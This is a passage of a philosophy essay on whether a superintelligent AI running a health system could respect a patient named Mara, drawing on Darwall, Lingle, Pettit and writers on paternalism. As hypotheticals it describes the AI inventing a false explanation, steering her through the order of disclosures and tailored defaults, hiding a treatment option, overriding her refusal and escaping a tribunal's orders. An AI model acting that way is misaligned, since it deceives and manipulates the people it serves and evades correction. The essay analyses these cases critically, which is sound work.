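Mara could still make demands of the system. Darwall thinks that anyone who has openly listened to a demand can't avoid taking it up, and that in doing so he responds to the speaker as a being with the same standing. This seems true of people, who would find it hard to treat "you're on my foot" as mere noise when the speaker is looking at them. But a machine could perhaps treat Mara's complaint only as evidence that she might sue.

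The philosopher David Enoch doubts that demands create any special kind of reason, and thinks they trigger reasons that were already there. For example, drivers always have a reason to stop if a pedestrian steps into the road, and a pedestrian triggers it by stepping out. Similarly, there might always be a reason to explain a decision if someone it affects asks, and Mara would trigger it by asking. A superintelligence could accept this without accepting that she had any authority over it. But it might then ask why there is such a reason, which Darwall's theory was meant to explain.

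In the same issue of Grazer Philosophische Studien, the philosopher Fabienne Peter agrees with Enoch about some cases, possibly including the foot. She thinks that demands matter in their own right when we can't work out what we ought to do from the other reasons we know of. This is less promising for Mara, because a superintelligence might be in that position less often than people. It could still be as unsure as anyone about hard moral questions, and then it would have more reason to treat her demands as settling something.

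Even if Mara has equal authority, it isn't obvious what she may demand. Darwall told the journal ethic@ that someone could use his approach to argue for a form of rule-utilitarianism on which people could demand something like equal attention to their preferences, though he didn't claim that the argument would be convincing. On that view, a system that counted her preferences equally with everyone else's might fully meet her demand even if it decided against her every time.

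### Mara asks for an explanation

A year after Mara refuses the operation, the health system cuts her check-ups from once a month to twice a year, and she asks why. She is competent to ask because she knows that the decision affects her and that the system made it.

The system might reply that it can't explain decisions about individual appointments. That could be unfair, but it wouldn't necessarily deny her standing. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, points out that telling someone she can't have a justification on this occasion treats her as the sort of being who can ask for one. If you throw a toaster out of the window and it hits a passer-by, you may have to explain yourself to him but not to the toaster, which can't ask for a justification.

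Suppose the system does answer. Mara couldn't follow the whole calculation, which may have used thousands of variables, but she doesn't need to. The system could tell her that patients like her rarely get worse within six months, and that the clinic has only forty appointments a week. She could understand this and reply that her own condition got worse in four months last time.

Some decisions might have no accurate explanation that she could follow. If so, Darwall's account limits what the system may demand of her. The system might be right that she should avoid a certain food for a reason no human could grasp. It could advise her not to eat the food, but that reason alone wouldn't justify blaming her if she did.

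Checking the explanation is harder than understanding it. The system might really have cut Mara's check-ups because it gives low priority to patients who reject its advice, and made up the point about the clinic afterwards. Mara can check some things herself, since counting forty appointments is much easier than scheduling them. She could also ask other patients who refused operations whether they lost their check-ups. For the rest, she would need somebody who can access and interpret the system's records, and that might have to be another machine, which she couldn't check either.

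Suppose Mara finds out that the explanation was false. She can blame the system, demand an apology and ask for her monthly check-ups back. Adam Smith, in a passage Darwall quotes, says that people who resent an injury mainly want whoever injured them to realise that they didn't deserve it. The system might realise this, admit what it did and restore the check-ups. If it doesn't, she may have no way to make it do anything.

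### Having the right without the power

People often have rights that they can't enforce. A shopkeeper in a town run by gangsters has a right to the money they take from him, although the police won't help and he would be foolish to resist. A blackmailer, by contrast, can make his victim pay but has no right to the money.

In his essay on Fichte, Darwall criticises Kant for connecting rights too closely with force. Kant wrote that a right and an "authorization to use coercion" are the same thing. If I have a right that you not interfere with me, I am justified in forcing you not to. This would permit Mara to force a superintelligence to respect her rights, but she lacks the power to do so. Darwall thinks others properly acknowledge a right by freely complying with it. On that view, Mara's inability to enforce her right to an honest explanation doesn't weaken the right, and the system can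 respect it without fearing her.

Humphries agrees with Darwall that recognising someone as an agent means seeing her as able, in principle, to hold you to account, but he argues that she must also be able to do it in practice. If a man sincerely believes that his colleagues may demand explanations from him, but he can ignore them whenever he likes, his belief is false because they can't hold him to account. If the workplace has rules that he can't ignore, they can hold him to account whatever he believes.

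Humphries connects this with republican political philosophy, particularly Philip Pettit's idea of freedom. For republicans, a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could change his mind. Humphries argues that recognition respect consists largely in not being vulnerable in this way. People need food, housing and safety, since someone who would starve if she objected can't really object. They also need ways of challenging those who interfere with them, which he calls contestatory powers.

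He takes two forms of contestatory power from Pettit. Workers have reciprocal power if they would all walk out when their managers refused to explain a change in their conditions. They have constitutional provision if the law lets them take the managers to a tribunal.

Reciprocal power would probably be of little use against a superintelligence, because withdrawing cooperation puts pressure only on a party that needs it. If patients walked out of a health system that was short of beds, they might ease the shortage. A strike by nurses would hurt the system only for as long as it needed nurses.

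A tribunal would be more useful if it could order the superintelligence to restore Mara's check-ups. But somebody other than the system would have to carry out the order. For example, the clerks might control the appointment book, or the city might be able to disconnect the system and run the clinics without it. If the system controlled both the appointment book and the electricity supply, the tribunal could only ask it to comply.

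Humphries doesn't think every lack of power shows a lack of respect. If a volcano destroys the crops, farmers may go hungry in a society that respects them, provided they could have claimed food if there had been any. Nobody can make Mara as capable as a superintelligence, just as nobody could stop the volcano, but somebody chose to put the system in charge of the clinics and could have kept the appointment book out of its control.

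The superintelligence could also improve her position. Humphries says that respecting people as agents includes doing our best to ensure that they can hold others to account. A superintelligence that respected Mara in this sense would keep records that auditors could read and would leave the city able to disconnect it. These measures are a useful but imperfect test of respect. A system that only pretended to respect people would have a reason to avoid them, but one that could easily outwit the auditors and the city's officials might grant these powers and lose very little.

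Humphries shows that acknowledgement doesn't give people a secure position, but it can still amount to a great deal even when they have no power to compel it. For example, an old man who can't leave his bed depends entirely on his daughter. When he complains that she has been reading his letters, she admits it, apologises and stops. He couldn't have made her do any of this. It would be odd to say she respects him less than a nursing home would if it left his letters alone only for fear of inspectors. Humphries can accept this, since he distinguishes between one person's respect for another and the position society gives the person respected.

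A superintelligence could respect Mara as the daughter respects her father. It could answer her questions honestly and restore her check-ups when she showed that it had wronged her, even if this made its schedule worse. It would be treating her as someone it had to answer to, not only as a source of useful information. But she would have no protection if it stopped respecting her, and she might not be able to tell whether it was sincere. The father has no protection either, but he has known his daughter for fifty years, which helps him judge her sincerity.

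## Whether respect requires interest in what the other thinks

A daughter who stops reading her father's letters when he complains probably cares what he thinks of her. In Darwall's 1977 account, neither recognition respect nor appraisal respect requires caring what the other person thinks, so someone could have both for a person without being at all curious about her opinions.

Lingle argues that Darwall left out the most important part of respect, which is taking an interest in how the other person sees things. She thinks recognition respect for persons derives from this interest. If she is right, recognition respect and appraisal respect aren't independent. A superintelligence that had nothing to learn from human opinions might then be able to give people only the outward treatment that respect requires.

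We talk of respecting people's characters and also their rights and decisions. This hardly seems an accident of language, but Darwall's two definitions don't explain the connection. Lingle thinks a single definition covering every case wouldn't explain much either, because it would be too thin. She therefore borrows a method that the philosopher Miranda Fricker used to explain blame. Fricker started from a central case, in which one person expresses blame to another to make him feel remorse, and argued that other kinds of blame serve the same purpose in different ways. Lingle's central case is appraisal respect, but she first tries to show that Darwall misdescribed it.

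### Stony and Saint

Lingle objects that we can also appraise a sunset positively, and that Darwall's account of appraisal respect gives no good reason why we admire the sunset but don't respect it. She adds that you can approve of someone without respecting him, although approval is a positive appraisal too. Darwall could partly answer both points by saying that he meant judgments of moral character, since a sunset has no character and you can approve of a new neighbour just because he is quiet.

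Lingle's next objection is harder to answer. She imagines a man, Stony, who admires the many virtues of a woman, Saint, and says he respects her for them. But he gets no pleasure from her approval and feels no shame when she disapproves of him. He treats her judgments like corrections from a maths tutor, which are usually right but nothing to get upset about. Lingle thinks Stony doesn't really respect Saint, because people who respect someone's character want that person to think well of them.

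Lingle also points out that we can judge someone worthy of respect without respecting her. She can see that Carolina Herrera is an excellent fashion designer, but she can't sincerely say that she respects her as one. She thinks Darwall mistook the grounds of appraisal respect for the attitude itself. A good opinion of someone is part of why we respect her, but respecting her involves something more.

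The case of Stony is persuasive, though it doesn't show that we must care about everything a respected person thinks of us. A magistrate can respect a burglar for owning up and not mind that he thinks his sentence is too long. But she would probably be hurt if he thought she had lied in court, because she respects him for his honesty.

A superintelligence could easily resemble Stony. It could rate the hospital cleaner's honesty as excellent and not care whether she thought it was a liar. Darwall would call this appraisal respect, and Lingle would call it only admiration.

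### Valuing a perspective

Lingle's example of real respect is Evan, who takes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson very seriously. When he doesn't understand what she thinks, he tries hard to work it out. When he disagrees with her, he still wants to know her reasons, and her ideas often appear in his papers. He does this more for her than for other philosophers he considers just as good.

According to Lingle, Evan respects Anderson because he is inclined to see philosophical questions as she does, and because this inclination comes from valuing her perspective. An employee who studies his boss's opinions to get promoted lacks this attitude. So does someone who reads Anderson only because she writes about a subject he likes.

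Evan also has to try to see the questions as Anderson does, beyond knowing how they look to her. Lingle compares this to a teacher suddenly seeing how a wrong answer made sense to a pupil. Finally, Evan has to be open to Anderson's influence. He needn't agree with her, but her view might direct his attention to something new, change his mind, make him proud or ashamed, or affect what he does.

Lingle thinks the point of this attitude is to understand another person. She argues that we care about being respected because we want others to want to understand us.

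### From interest to treatment

Nobody can take this much interest in everyone's philosophy, but Lingle thinks we can value everyone's perspective on what she calls the question of living together. The question is how each person can pursue her own aims, given that people lead separate lives, their aims conflict, and no one's life is more important than anyone else's.

Suppose the health system could shorten every patient's wait by a day by closing a small clinic, but one man on dialysis can't get to any other clinic. Many people would say that closing it is wrong because nobody could justify it to him, however large the total benefit. Lingle notices that people who say this judge whether the plan is acceptable by looking at it from the man's side. Someone who respected everybody this way would follow only principles they could justify to each person affected.

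Someone who doesn't value each person's perspective on how to live together could still follow the same principles as someone who does. Lingle says that such a person would treat people with respect without respecting them, just as someone can treat a child lovingly without loving her. She thinks Darwall's recognition respect for persons amounts to acting as one would if one valued each person's perspective.

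Lingle defends this definition by considering what happens when someone breaks these principles. If a man wrongs a woman, her blame and forgiveness matter to him in a way that a bystander's don't. Darwall attributed this to her authority, but Lingle attributes it to the purpose of blame and forgiveness, which is to get him to see what he did from her point of view. If he apologises only because she made a fuss, she can reasonably reject the apology, since it ignores her objection. He originally failed in his outward conduct, but she now asks for the interest in her point of view that lies behind such conduct. Lingle takes this as evidence that the rules of respectful treatment come from that interest.

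The argument explains well why a grudging apology is so unsatisfying. But it wouldn't convince a superintelligence that thought its own life mattered more than Mara's, because Lingle assumes that no one's life does. A superintelligence could also predict exactly which apology would satisfy Mara and compose it without caring about her objection.

Lingle also makes recognition respect more superficial than Darwall did. Kriegel and Timmons point out in *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons* that Darwall described it as a state of mind in which seeing that someone is a person limits what one is willing to do to her.

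Even without Evan's curiosity, a superintelligence could therefore do more than imitate respect. It could refuse to sedate Mara because she is a person, yet have no interest in why she turned down the operation. Lingle would count this only as respectful treatment, but it is more than holding back for fear of being caught. It may also be all the superintelligence owes her. Lingle leaves open whether we have a duty to feel respect as well as show it, since people can't always make themselves take an interest in someone.

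### When there is nothing left to learn

The health system plans to close a maternity ward and asks for comments. It has already predicted what every patient will write and expects no surprises. Evan reads Anderson partly because he hopes she has noticed something he missed. The system has no such hope, so it might seem that the system could only pretend to be interested in the comments.

On Lingle's account, being able to predict someone's reactions is a sign of having understood her. A man married for forty years may know exactly what his wife will say about a film and still ask her. Lingle's similar example is sharing something you love with a person you love, which people don't normally do to learn about that person's mind.

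To understand a patient in Lingle's sense, the system would have to grasp how her opinions fit together and what reasons she has for them. It might predict patients' comments without this understanding, using their ages and addresses, much as it would forecast flu admissions.

The patients' perspectives also matter in a different way from Anderson's. If Anderson is wrong about a philosophical question, Evan can set her view aside without missing any of the truth about that question. But whether the closure is acceptable depends partly on what a two-hour journey in labour would mean to a woman, so the system can't treat her perspective as a poor measure of something it can measure better itself.

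The system might reply that it can take her perspective into account without asking her, but she may not have a view yet. Pettit's *A Conversive Theory of Respect* (2021) explains that people can deliberately make up their minds by considering the evidence and what makes each option attractive. If the system acts on its forecast, the woman never gets to do this. Pettit counts pre-empting someone's choice as interference, and gives the example of asking a man's companion, "Does he take sugar?" The companion may well know, but the man could have answered for himself.

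A forecast also can't do everything her answer could. She might be willing to give her place at the nearer hospital to a woman with a riskier pregnancy. The system may know that she would agree if asked, but she hasn't given up her place until she does.

### The failed inventor

Some perspectives contain almost no useful information about their subject. In *The Idea of Equality*, Williams (2005) describes a man who spends his life trying to build a machine that could never work. A history of technology can leave him out, because from a technical point of view he is just a failed inventor. But from what Williams calls the human point of view, it matters that he wanted to succeed and spent years trying. Williams thinks we owe each person "an effort at identification", which means trying to see the world as that person does, including the label others have put on them.

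An engineer would learn nothing from this man's beliefs about his machine, because they are false. If we should still try to see things his way, a perspective must have some value besides what it teaches us about the world. A superintelligence might consider every human inventor a failure by its own standards, but it would have the same reason we do to consider what their work meant to them.

Suppose the superintelligence already knows how much the machine means to the man, and wants the land under his workshop for a power station. If it scraps the machine without a word to him, it has no gap in its knowledge to fill, but it has failed to give any weight to what it knows. This is a reply to the objection that interest in what the man thinks is still a search for information, only about him instead of the machine.

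Williams also sees a limit to looking at the world from another person's point of view. People who have been thoroughly exploited or degraded may come to see themselves exactly as their exploiters do. After twenty years of hearing that a superintelligence's forecasts are better than theirs, patients might tell it that their opinions aren't worth having. If it then looked at the world from their point of view, it would find only its own low rating of them. Williams concludes that respect also forbids us to suppress or destroy a person's awareness of what she is doing. A superintelligence would therefore have to take care not to produce the deference that it then reports as the patients' view.

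### Shame before a lesser mind

You can see things from another person's point of view and remain sure that yours is better. Buss (1999), in *Respect for Persons*, thinks shame can break this confidence. A man who tells a cruel joke may see nothing wrong with it until he notices a colleague looking at him. He then feels his own view of the joke was inadequate, even if he hadn't accepted her standard beforehand. Buss argues that experiences like this reveal that we must take other people's points of view seriously, whatever anyone wants, but she doesn't infer that everyone's aims are equally important.

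Buss's account demands more than Williams's. Williams asks us to understand how the world looks to someone else, whereas in Buss's account that person's view can show us that we were wrong. A superintelligence might understand how the world looks to humans but never learn from their views that it was wrong.

Buss doesn't think shame is strictly necessary for morality. She suggests that a moral agent without shame might resemble God, in that the agent's personal desires might not influence which considerations it took most seriously. A superintelligence with its own projects might be influenced by its desires in this way. If it distorted the truth to get a project approved and felt nothing when a cleaner found out, it would need some other way of noticing that its aims had affected its judgment.

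A superintelligence might say that it can't feel shame before beings so far below it, as most people can't before a sheep. But Buss allows that people who can't feel shame when certain animals look at them may have the same handicap as a shameless sociopath. If she is right, the superintelligence's indifference to human reproach could be a defect, and we couldn't infer from it whether the reproach was deserved.

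### Reasons and whatever works

Pettit thinks that respecting people means treating them as beings you can reason with, which doesn't require finding them interesting. If you want someone to believe or do something, you offer her reasons and leave her free to reject them. This rules out force, threats and deception, as well as shunning people or talking about them as though they weren't there. Friends can still tease each other or go for a walk without debating anything, since neither conflicts with being able to reason together.

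Pettit thinks people can have this capacity equally even if some are much more reliable thinkers than others. He writes about adult humans but allows for suitably similar agents, so a superintelligence and Mara might both qualify. The question is whether they could have the right kind of conversation when one of them knows in advance which reasons will persuade the other.

Mara's condition gets worse, and the system again recommends the operation. It knows twenty true and relevant facts and can predict how each would affect her. It first tells her that she could be walking without pain by June, in time for her niece's wedding. It mentions the small risk of permanent numbness only once she is imagining herself dancing. Everything it says is true, and she agrees to the operation.

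It isn't wrong to know what will persuade someone, and the wedding is a good reason for Mara to have the operation. But the system chose when to mention the numbness so that she would give it less thought.

Pettit's rules against deception cover this if the effect depends on Mara not noticing it. He says that the rules of conversation prohibit hidden manipulation that misdirects people, and that we can tell because people naturally complain or withdraw when they discover it. The system could therefore ask whether the effect would remain if it explained its method to her. It could tell her that it mentioned the wedding first because it expected that to move her, and that she should think about the numbness again before deciding. If she would still agree, the reasons probably persuaded her.

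The case is harder if the system is so persuasive that it could have convinced Mara either way. Pettit thinks conversation depends on shared standards, by which the same evidence should lead careful people in the same direction. If the system could have got Mara to refuse by presenting the same twenty facts in another order, its choice of order settled her decision, rather than the facts. Telling her this might not help, because the system could choose the most persuasive way of telling her. It would do better to give her the facts in an order it hadn't picked for its effect on her, or to let a second system argue for refusing.

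Pettit's treatment of nudges has a similar gap. A nudge makes one choice more likely without removing or misrepresenting any option, for example by making it the default. He thinks nudges are compatible with respect if some default is unavoidable and the one chosen doesn't mislead anybody. A superintelligence could meet both conditions on every form it sent to patients and still tailor each patient's defaults so that nearly all of them did what it wanted. Each form would pass Pettit's test, but together the forms would leave the patients' own reasons with very little effect on their choices.

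He also requires respect to be robust. Someone who reasons with you only when it is convenient doesn't respect you, just as someone who helps you only when it suits him is a fake friend even on the days when he helps. If the system would have threatened to cancel Mara's check-ups had she said no again, it didn't respect her even while it was giving her reasons. You can often test a human salesman by refusing and seeing whether he turns nasty. A superintelligence whose arguments nearly always succeed would seldom face a refusal, so people would have few chances to test it.

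The same requirement bears on whether the system is really listening. In the conversations Pettit describes, when one speaker objects, the other goes back to something they both accept and starts again from there. The system may never visibly do this, because it has foreseen Mara's objections and allowed for them. It can still be open to her views. Suppose it would have recommended physiotherapy if she had cared more about avoiding numbness than about dancing. Then her priorities have influenced it, though she didn't see it happen.

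Mara still needs to be able to say what she thinks. Pettit uses Hegel's story of the master and the slave to explain why power can prevent this. The master may want an honest conversation, but both know he can resort to force whenever he disagrees. The slave therefore watches what he says and tries to keep the master happy. Pettit doubts that someone with such power can credibly give it up by himself, and thinks the law has to limit it. Mara might similarly praise the system's advice for fear of losing her check-ups, even if the system would never take them away.

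## When a low view of human judgment becomes a reason to overrule it

The system might take away Mara's check-ups to punish her. It could also take decisions away from her for a kinder reason, to protect her from choosing badly. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means overruling or steering another person's choice for her own good. A paternalistic system limits what Mara may do because it rates her judgment poorly.

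Some invented numbers can illustrate her original refusal of the operation. A good outcome is walking without pain in two years' time, which she agrees is what she wants. Her chance of this is 60 per cent if she refuses and 95 per cent if she has the operation. The system has calculated both figures correctly.

### The insult in a low opinion

Some philosophers think that paternalism is wrong because of the low opinion behind it. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019) sets out the two best-known versions of this view, the first of which is Seana Shiffrin's. On her account, you act paternalistically if you substitute your judgment or agency for someone else's, in a matter that is legitimately theirs to control, because you think yours is better. You needn't use force or be trying to help them. Shiffrin's example is a philosopher at a conference who hears a colleague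 asking an important question badly, interrupts him and asks it properly, perhaps only because she wants to hear the answer.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks this definition is too broad because it doesn't require the paternalist to be trying to improve the other person's welfare, interests or values. But he agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism requires a negative judgment. The paternalist acts because she doubts that the other person would manage the decision well, even with the relevant information. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because it treats a free and equal citizen as an inferior.

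If the system sedated Mara and operated because it thought she had chosen badly, it would be paternalistic on both definitions. It would be just as paternalistic if it overruled her to raise her chance from 94 per cent to 95, because it would still be substituting its judgment for hers. If it overruled her only because patients who choose badly take up more appointments later, Shiffrin would still call this paternalism, but Quong wouldn't.

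Both accounts are a problem for the compatibility claim because, according to them, it is insulting to act on the kind of low rating that the claim treats as harmless. But Shiffrin and Quong, like Carter in his account of opacity respect, object only to acting on the rating, not to having it.

Fox objects that a low opinion can't be anyone's whole motive. Believing that the Earth is round won't make you set sail unless you also want to get to India. Likewise, the system would act on its belief that Mara reasons badly only if it also had some aim, and Fox thinks the aim matters morally. He imagines an impartial utilitarian who travels around interfering in people's lives to increase total happiness. This man might make you happier without caring about you at all. Fox uses "paternalism" only for interference that comes from care for the particular person. He says the insult in paternalism is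 an ordinary failure of recognition respect, not a special kind of insult. Genuine care makes paternalism less bad and gives the paternalist a partial excuse if he was wrong to interfere.

A daughter who hides her father's car keys has this excuse even if he was still fit to drive. Whether a superintelligence could have it depends on its goal. It resembles the daughter if its goal is for Mara in particular to walk without pain, but the travelling utilitarian if its goal is to improve its figures for the city and Mara is the easiest patient to improve them with.

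### When the low opinion is correct

If your brother-in-law takes over your finances because he thinks you can't add up, you can show him your accounts to prove him wrong. Mara can't prove the system wrong, because its belief that she has chosen badly is true, at least by the measure she accepted, and the system has excellent evidence for it.

David Enoch asks what could be morally objectionable about having a low view of someone's judgment. He considers whether moral considerations could require us to think better of people's judgment than the evidence supports, and concludes that this won't work. He instead looks for an account of why paternalism is wrong that doesn't depend on any flaw in the paternalist's belief. For example, even if a friend does nothing wrong in knowing that you will soon give up your diet, she may wrong you by locking your fridge.

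This supports the compatibility claim, since it means that an accurate belief about humans is not itself disrespectful. But an accurate belief doesn't make treatment based on it acceptable. In *Treating like a child* (2020), the philosopher Mark Schroeder remarks that being treated like a child can offend even a child's dignity. His four-year-old son objects to it, especially from his sister. She is probably right that her brother's judgment is worse than hers. His annoyance doesn't prove that she has wronged him, but people clearly can resent such treatment even when it doesn't rest on a mistake.

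Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, goes further than Enoch and denies that acting on a justified low view has to be disrespectful. He argues against Quong that people's equal moral standing never depended on their choosing equally well, so a state that acts on the fact that they choose badly doesn't deny that standing. Turner thinks Quong's worry is really about social status. Citizens may look down on people whom the state treats as needing help, and officials may despise the people they govern. A government therefore has to reassure its citizens that it merely thinks it can do better for them and does not consider itself superior to them.

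That reassurance would be harder for a superintelligence to give. Legislators who pass a seat-belt law have to wear seat belts too, and some of them voted for it because they know they forget, so the law doesn't imply that anyone is superior. A superintelligence that overruled Mara would be correcting a weakness it could never share. It might not despise her, but it couldn't point to a rule that bound them both.

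Turner's argument also proves less than it may seem to. Even if an accurate judgment doesn't lower Mara's moral standing, she may have a right to decide, which the system would violate by operating. The wrong would then not depend on what the system thinks of her.

### A will that settles the matter

Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) describes a doctor who does what her patient wants and still fails to respect him. Bob has had a stroke and needs surgery to place a feeding tube. He understands the risks and benefits, and he refuses. His doctor considers what would be best for him, gives great weight to his wishes, and tells him she has decided that he shouldn't have the surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob is annoyed because the decision wasn't hers to make.

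Groll explains the mistake by distinguishing two ways a person's will can be decisive. The doctor treated Bob's will as "substantially decisive", meaning that it was the weightiest consideration in her judgment of what was good for him. She should have treated it as "structurally decisive", like an order that only he could give. A competent patient's refusal sets aside the question of what would be good for him, much as one of Raz's exclusionary reasons would.

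Whether the system overrules Mara can depend on how much harm overruling her would do. If a good outcome is worth 100 points to her, refusing is worth 60 points on average and the operation 95. A system that weighs everything would also count the harm of being overruled, such as her distress and her loss of control over her life. If that harm is 20 points, the operation is still worth 75, so the system operates. If it is 40, the operation is worth only 55, so the system leaves her alone.

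In the second case Mara gets what she wants, but only because she would have been so upset. A calmer patient would have been overruled, and the system could get its way with Mara by making her mind less. If the system treats her refusal as structurally decisive, it doesn't weigh her distress against the benefit of the operation. It can tell her both figures, urge her to reconsider and offer her a second opinion, but the decision would still be hers even if her chance without the operation fell from 60 per cent to 20.

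Groll contrasts demands with claims about what is true. If Mara claims that the operation is no more likely to help her than doing nothing, the system has less reason to believe her the more evidence it has against the claim. It can't coherently say that her claim is false but that her making it is a reason to believe it, whereas it can coherently say that complying with her demand will do no good but that the demand is still a reason to comply. A superintelligence's greater knowledge therefore gives it less reason to believe Mara's claim, but no less reason to comply with her demand. The system could have a very low opinion of her reasoning and still give her full recognition respect.

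It works only if her authority to make the demand doesn't come from her being a good judge of her own interests. John Stuart Mill and others have thought that we give people authority over their own lives because doing so has good effects, and Groll leaves open whether they are right. If they are, a superintelligence could argue that the arrangement made sense when nobody knew Mara's interests better than she did, but no longer does.

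Darwall rejects this explanation. In a 2006 essay, he distinguishes autonomy as a benefit from autonomy of the will, which is a person's authority to demand that others let her make her own choices, within limits. Mara's life may go better if she runs it herself, but that is one more benefit for a benefactor to weigh, like the 40 points. Darwall thinks paternalism is objectionable mainly because it fails to recognise her authority, so it would be objectionable even in a benefactor who was never wrong. A superintelligence comes closer to being such a benefactor than any human could, and most of Mara's protection against it depends on Darwall being right.

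### Whether her good counts at all

Groll doesn't think authority explains every case. He imagines two company owners who ban trans fats from the staff cafeteria, each purely for her employees' good. Eleanor does it although they all object. Zella does it because her employees asked her to and she agrees it would be good for them. Neither thinks she needs their permission, but only Eleanor seems to do anything wrong. Groll suggests that the difference is in their attitudes, because only Eleanor acts on the belief that her employees will fail to use good judgment.

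This brings back the low opinion of human judgment, and the problem that the opinion may be true. Groll admits that he hasn't solved this problem. He finds it hard to say why others shouldn't step in when someone really is about to choose badly and could have chosen well. He thinks the answer would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy.

*Why paternalism is wrong when it is wrong* offers one. The paper compares a person's good to her body or property. Just as you control how others may use your house, you control whether they may act for your benefit, and someone who does so without properly consulting you trespasses. A neighbour who lets himself in and repaints your kitchen can't justify it by pointing out that it looks much better. Likewise, the extra 35 points would benefit Mara, but the system isn't entitled to decide whether she gets them.

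Other philosophers doubt that her good can be so completely excluded as a reason. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) argues that Groll misidentifies the right that competent adults have, because he gives each adult a right to be the only person who acts solely for that adult's good. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, rejects the whole strategy of showing that something about a person's situation excludes acting for her benefit, and looks for an explanation that doesn't rely on exclusion.

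Between humans this disagreement can seem unimportant, because both sides would usually leave Bob alone. With a superintelligence it matters more. If Mara's authority merely outweighs her good, a large enough benefit could outweigh her authority, and more capable systems will have larger benefits to offer. One system might raise her chance from 60 per cent to 95, and its successor might add thirty healthy years to her life. If her authority excludes such considerations, she could turn down the thirty years as well. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it is probably the best argument against exclusion.

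Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, argues that benefits to people can justify laws that force them to do what is good for them. In one of her examples, a stranger is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Almost everyone would stop him, but doing so serves his own purpose, because he wants a sports drink. If Mara refused the operation because she thought it killed half of all patients, she would be making a similar mistake, and the system could correct it by telling her the true figure. Overruling her once she knows the figures would be what Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, calls hard paternalism, which overrides a choice known to be voluntary enough to be the person's own. Conly also wants a democratically elected government to do the coercing, a condition a superintelligence wouldn't meet just by being right.

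Even so, Mara seems to be working against herself, since she wants to walk without pain and has chosen the option that makes it less likely. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that respecting a person's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. On this view the system would have reason to respect both Mara's refusal and her wish to walk without pain, and the refusal wouldn't automatically win. But the system should be careful about deciding which preferences are the informed ones. Her cousin may have died on an operating table, and she may want above all not to die that way. The 95 per cent would then be correct, but it measures only whether she can walk without pain, which would matter less to her than she had said.

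### Advice, nudges and missing options

A superintelligence would seldom need to sedate anyone, because it could get most patients to have the operation by much gentler means. The gentlest is to tell them the figures and recommend the operation. Advice leaves the decision with Mara, though a superintelligence that reasons far better than she does might be able to persuade her of nearly anything.

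The system could also book the operation for her and let her cancel with a single message. This is a nudge, and because it is meant for her own good, Grill would call it libertarian paternalism. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy, though he says this alone doesn't settle which are wrong. Timing seems to matter. A provisional booking may only prompt Mara to consider the operation if she hasn't yet thought about it, but if the system books it again every month after she has refused, it is treating her refusal as if she were only putting the operation off.

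Acting before a person has formed a view can also be paternalistic. In another of Groll's cases, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anybody might do this, so she isn't going against his will, but he would be very upset if he found out. Groll counts her as paternalistic because Ernest's will played no part in her decision. A superintelligence could treat people this way constantly by solving their problems before they noticed them, which would leave them with few decisions for it to override.

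In Fox's example, Angus is trying to quit smoking, but he usually weakens in the first week when he sees his favourite brand. Every morning his brother Malcolm buys all the cartons in the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may even make him freer, since Angus wants to quit. Fox still thinks this is plainly paternalistic, because Malcolm treats his brother like a child and bypasses his critical faculties when he could have talked to him.

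The system could do the same to Mara by leaving physiotherapy off the list of treatments it shows her. She sees only two options, the operation or more pain, and signs the consent form. No one has forced her or lied to her, and the hospital would record that she agreed with the advice. If physiotherapy would have given her the 60 per cent chance, she has lost the option she would have chosen and doesn't know it existed.

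On one theory, paternalism is objectionable because of what it expresses about the other person. Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, replies that this would make secret paternalism impossible and would let governments remove the objection to a policy through clever public relations. Both replies are stronger when the paternalist is a superintelligence, which would be very good at secrecy and public relations. Mara never learns that a line is missing from her list, so the omission expresses nothing to her, but the system has still taken a decision that was hers.

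Withholding information can be harder to condemn. The system knows that frightening stories affect Mara more than statistics do, so it might keep accounts of botched operations out of her search results, which would make her beliefs about the risk more accurate. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, examines the view that interfering with someone's inquiry is justified when it is likely to improve what that person knows or believes. She argues that defenders of this view face a dilemma when they explain why the improvement is valuable, whether they say that it serves the person's wellbeing or that it is valuable as knowledge. In Mara's case, the system could easily show her the stories instead and tell her how many operations went well for each one that didn't.

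The system would also have to decide whether to use these methods on everybody. Suppose patients who reason as Mara does have a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome when they choose for themselves, and more careful patients have a 90 per cent chance. If the system removes the risky options for Mara's group only, both groups do well but only the careful patients keep their choice. If it removes them for everyone, the careful patients lose their choice and their chance of a good outcome rises by five percentage points. If it leaves everyone free, Mara's group does much worse. Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, describe this as a dilemma between protecting people equally and equally respecting their moral power over their own good. They think that singling a group out can be disrespectful even when the group benefits. Turner similarly prefers general rules because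 they are less likely to stigmatise anyone.

A rule for all humans would avoid stigma among them. But if artificial minds in the same city kept the right to make their own mistakes, the rule would mark out humans as the group that couldn't be trusted with that right.

### Wikler's question

Doctors already treat some adults as unable to decide for themselves. Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who needs the same feeding tube and also refuses it. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't understand the risks and believes in conspiracies about his doctor. Somebody else therefore decides for him. His wishes still matter, because surgery he hates may be bad for him, but they matter only as part of what is good for him. Groll's arguments therefore support Mara only if the system treats her as it should treat Bob, and it might judge that, compared with itself, she is more like Carl.

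The bioethicist Daniel Wikler raised this problem in a 1979 paper about people with mild intellectual disabilities. Societies have often restricted these people's control over their money, contracts and marriages to protect them. Wikler asked why, if average adults may manage the affairs of people with mild disabilities because average adults reason better, highly gifted adults may not manage the affairs of average adults.

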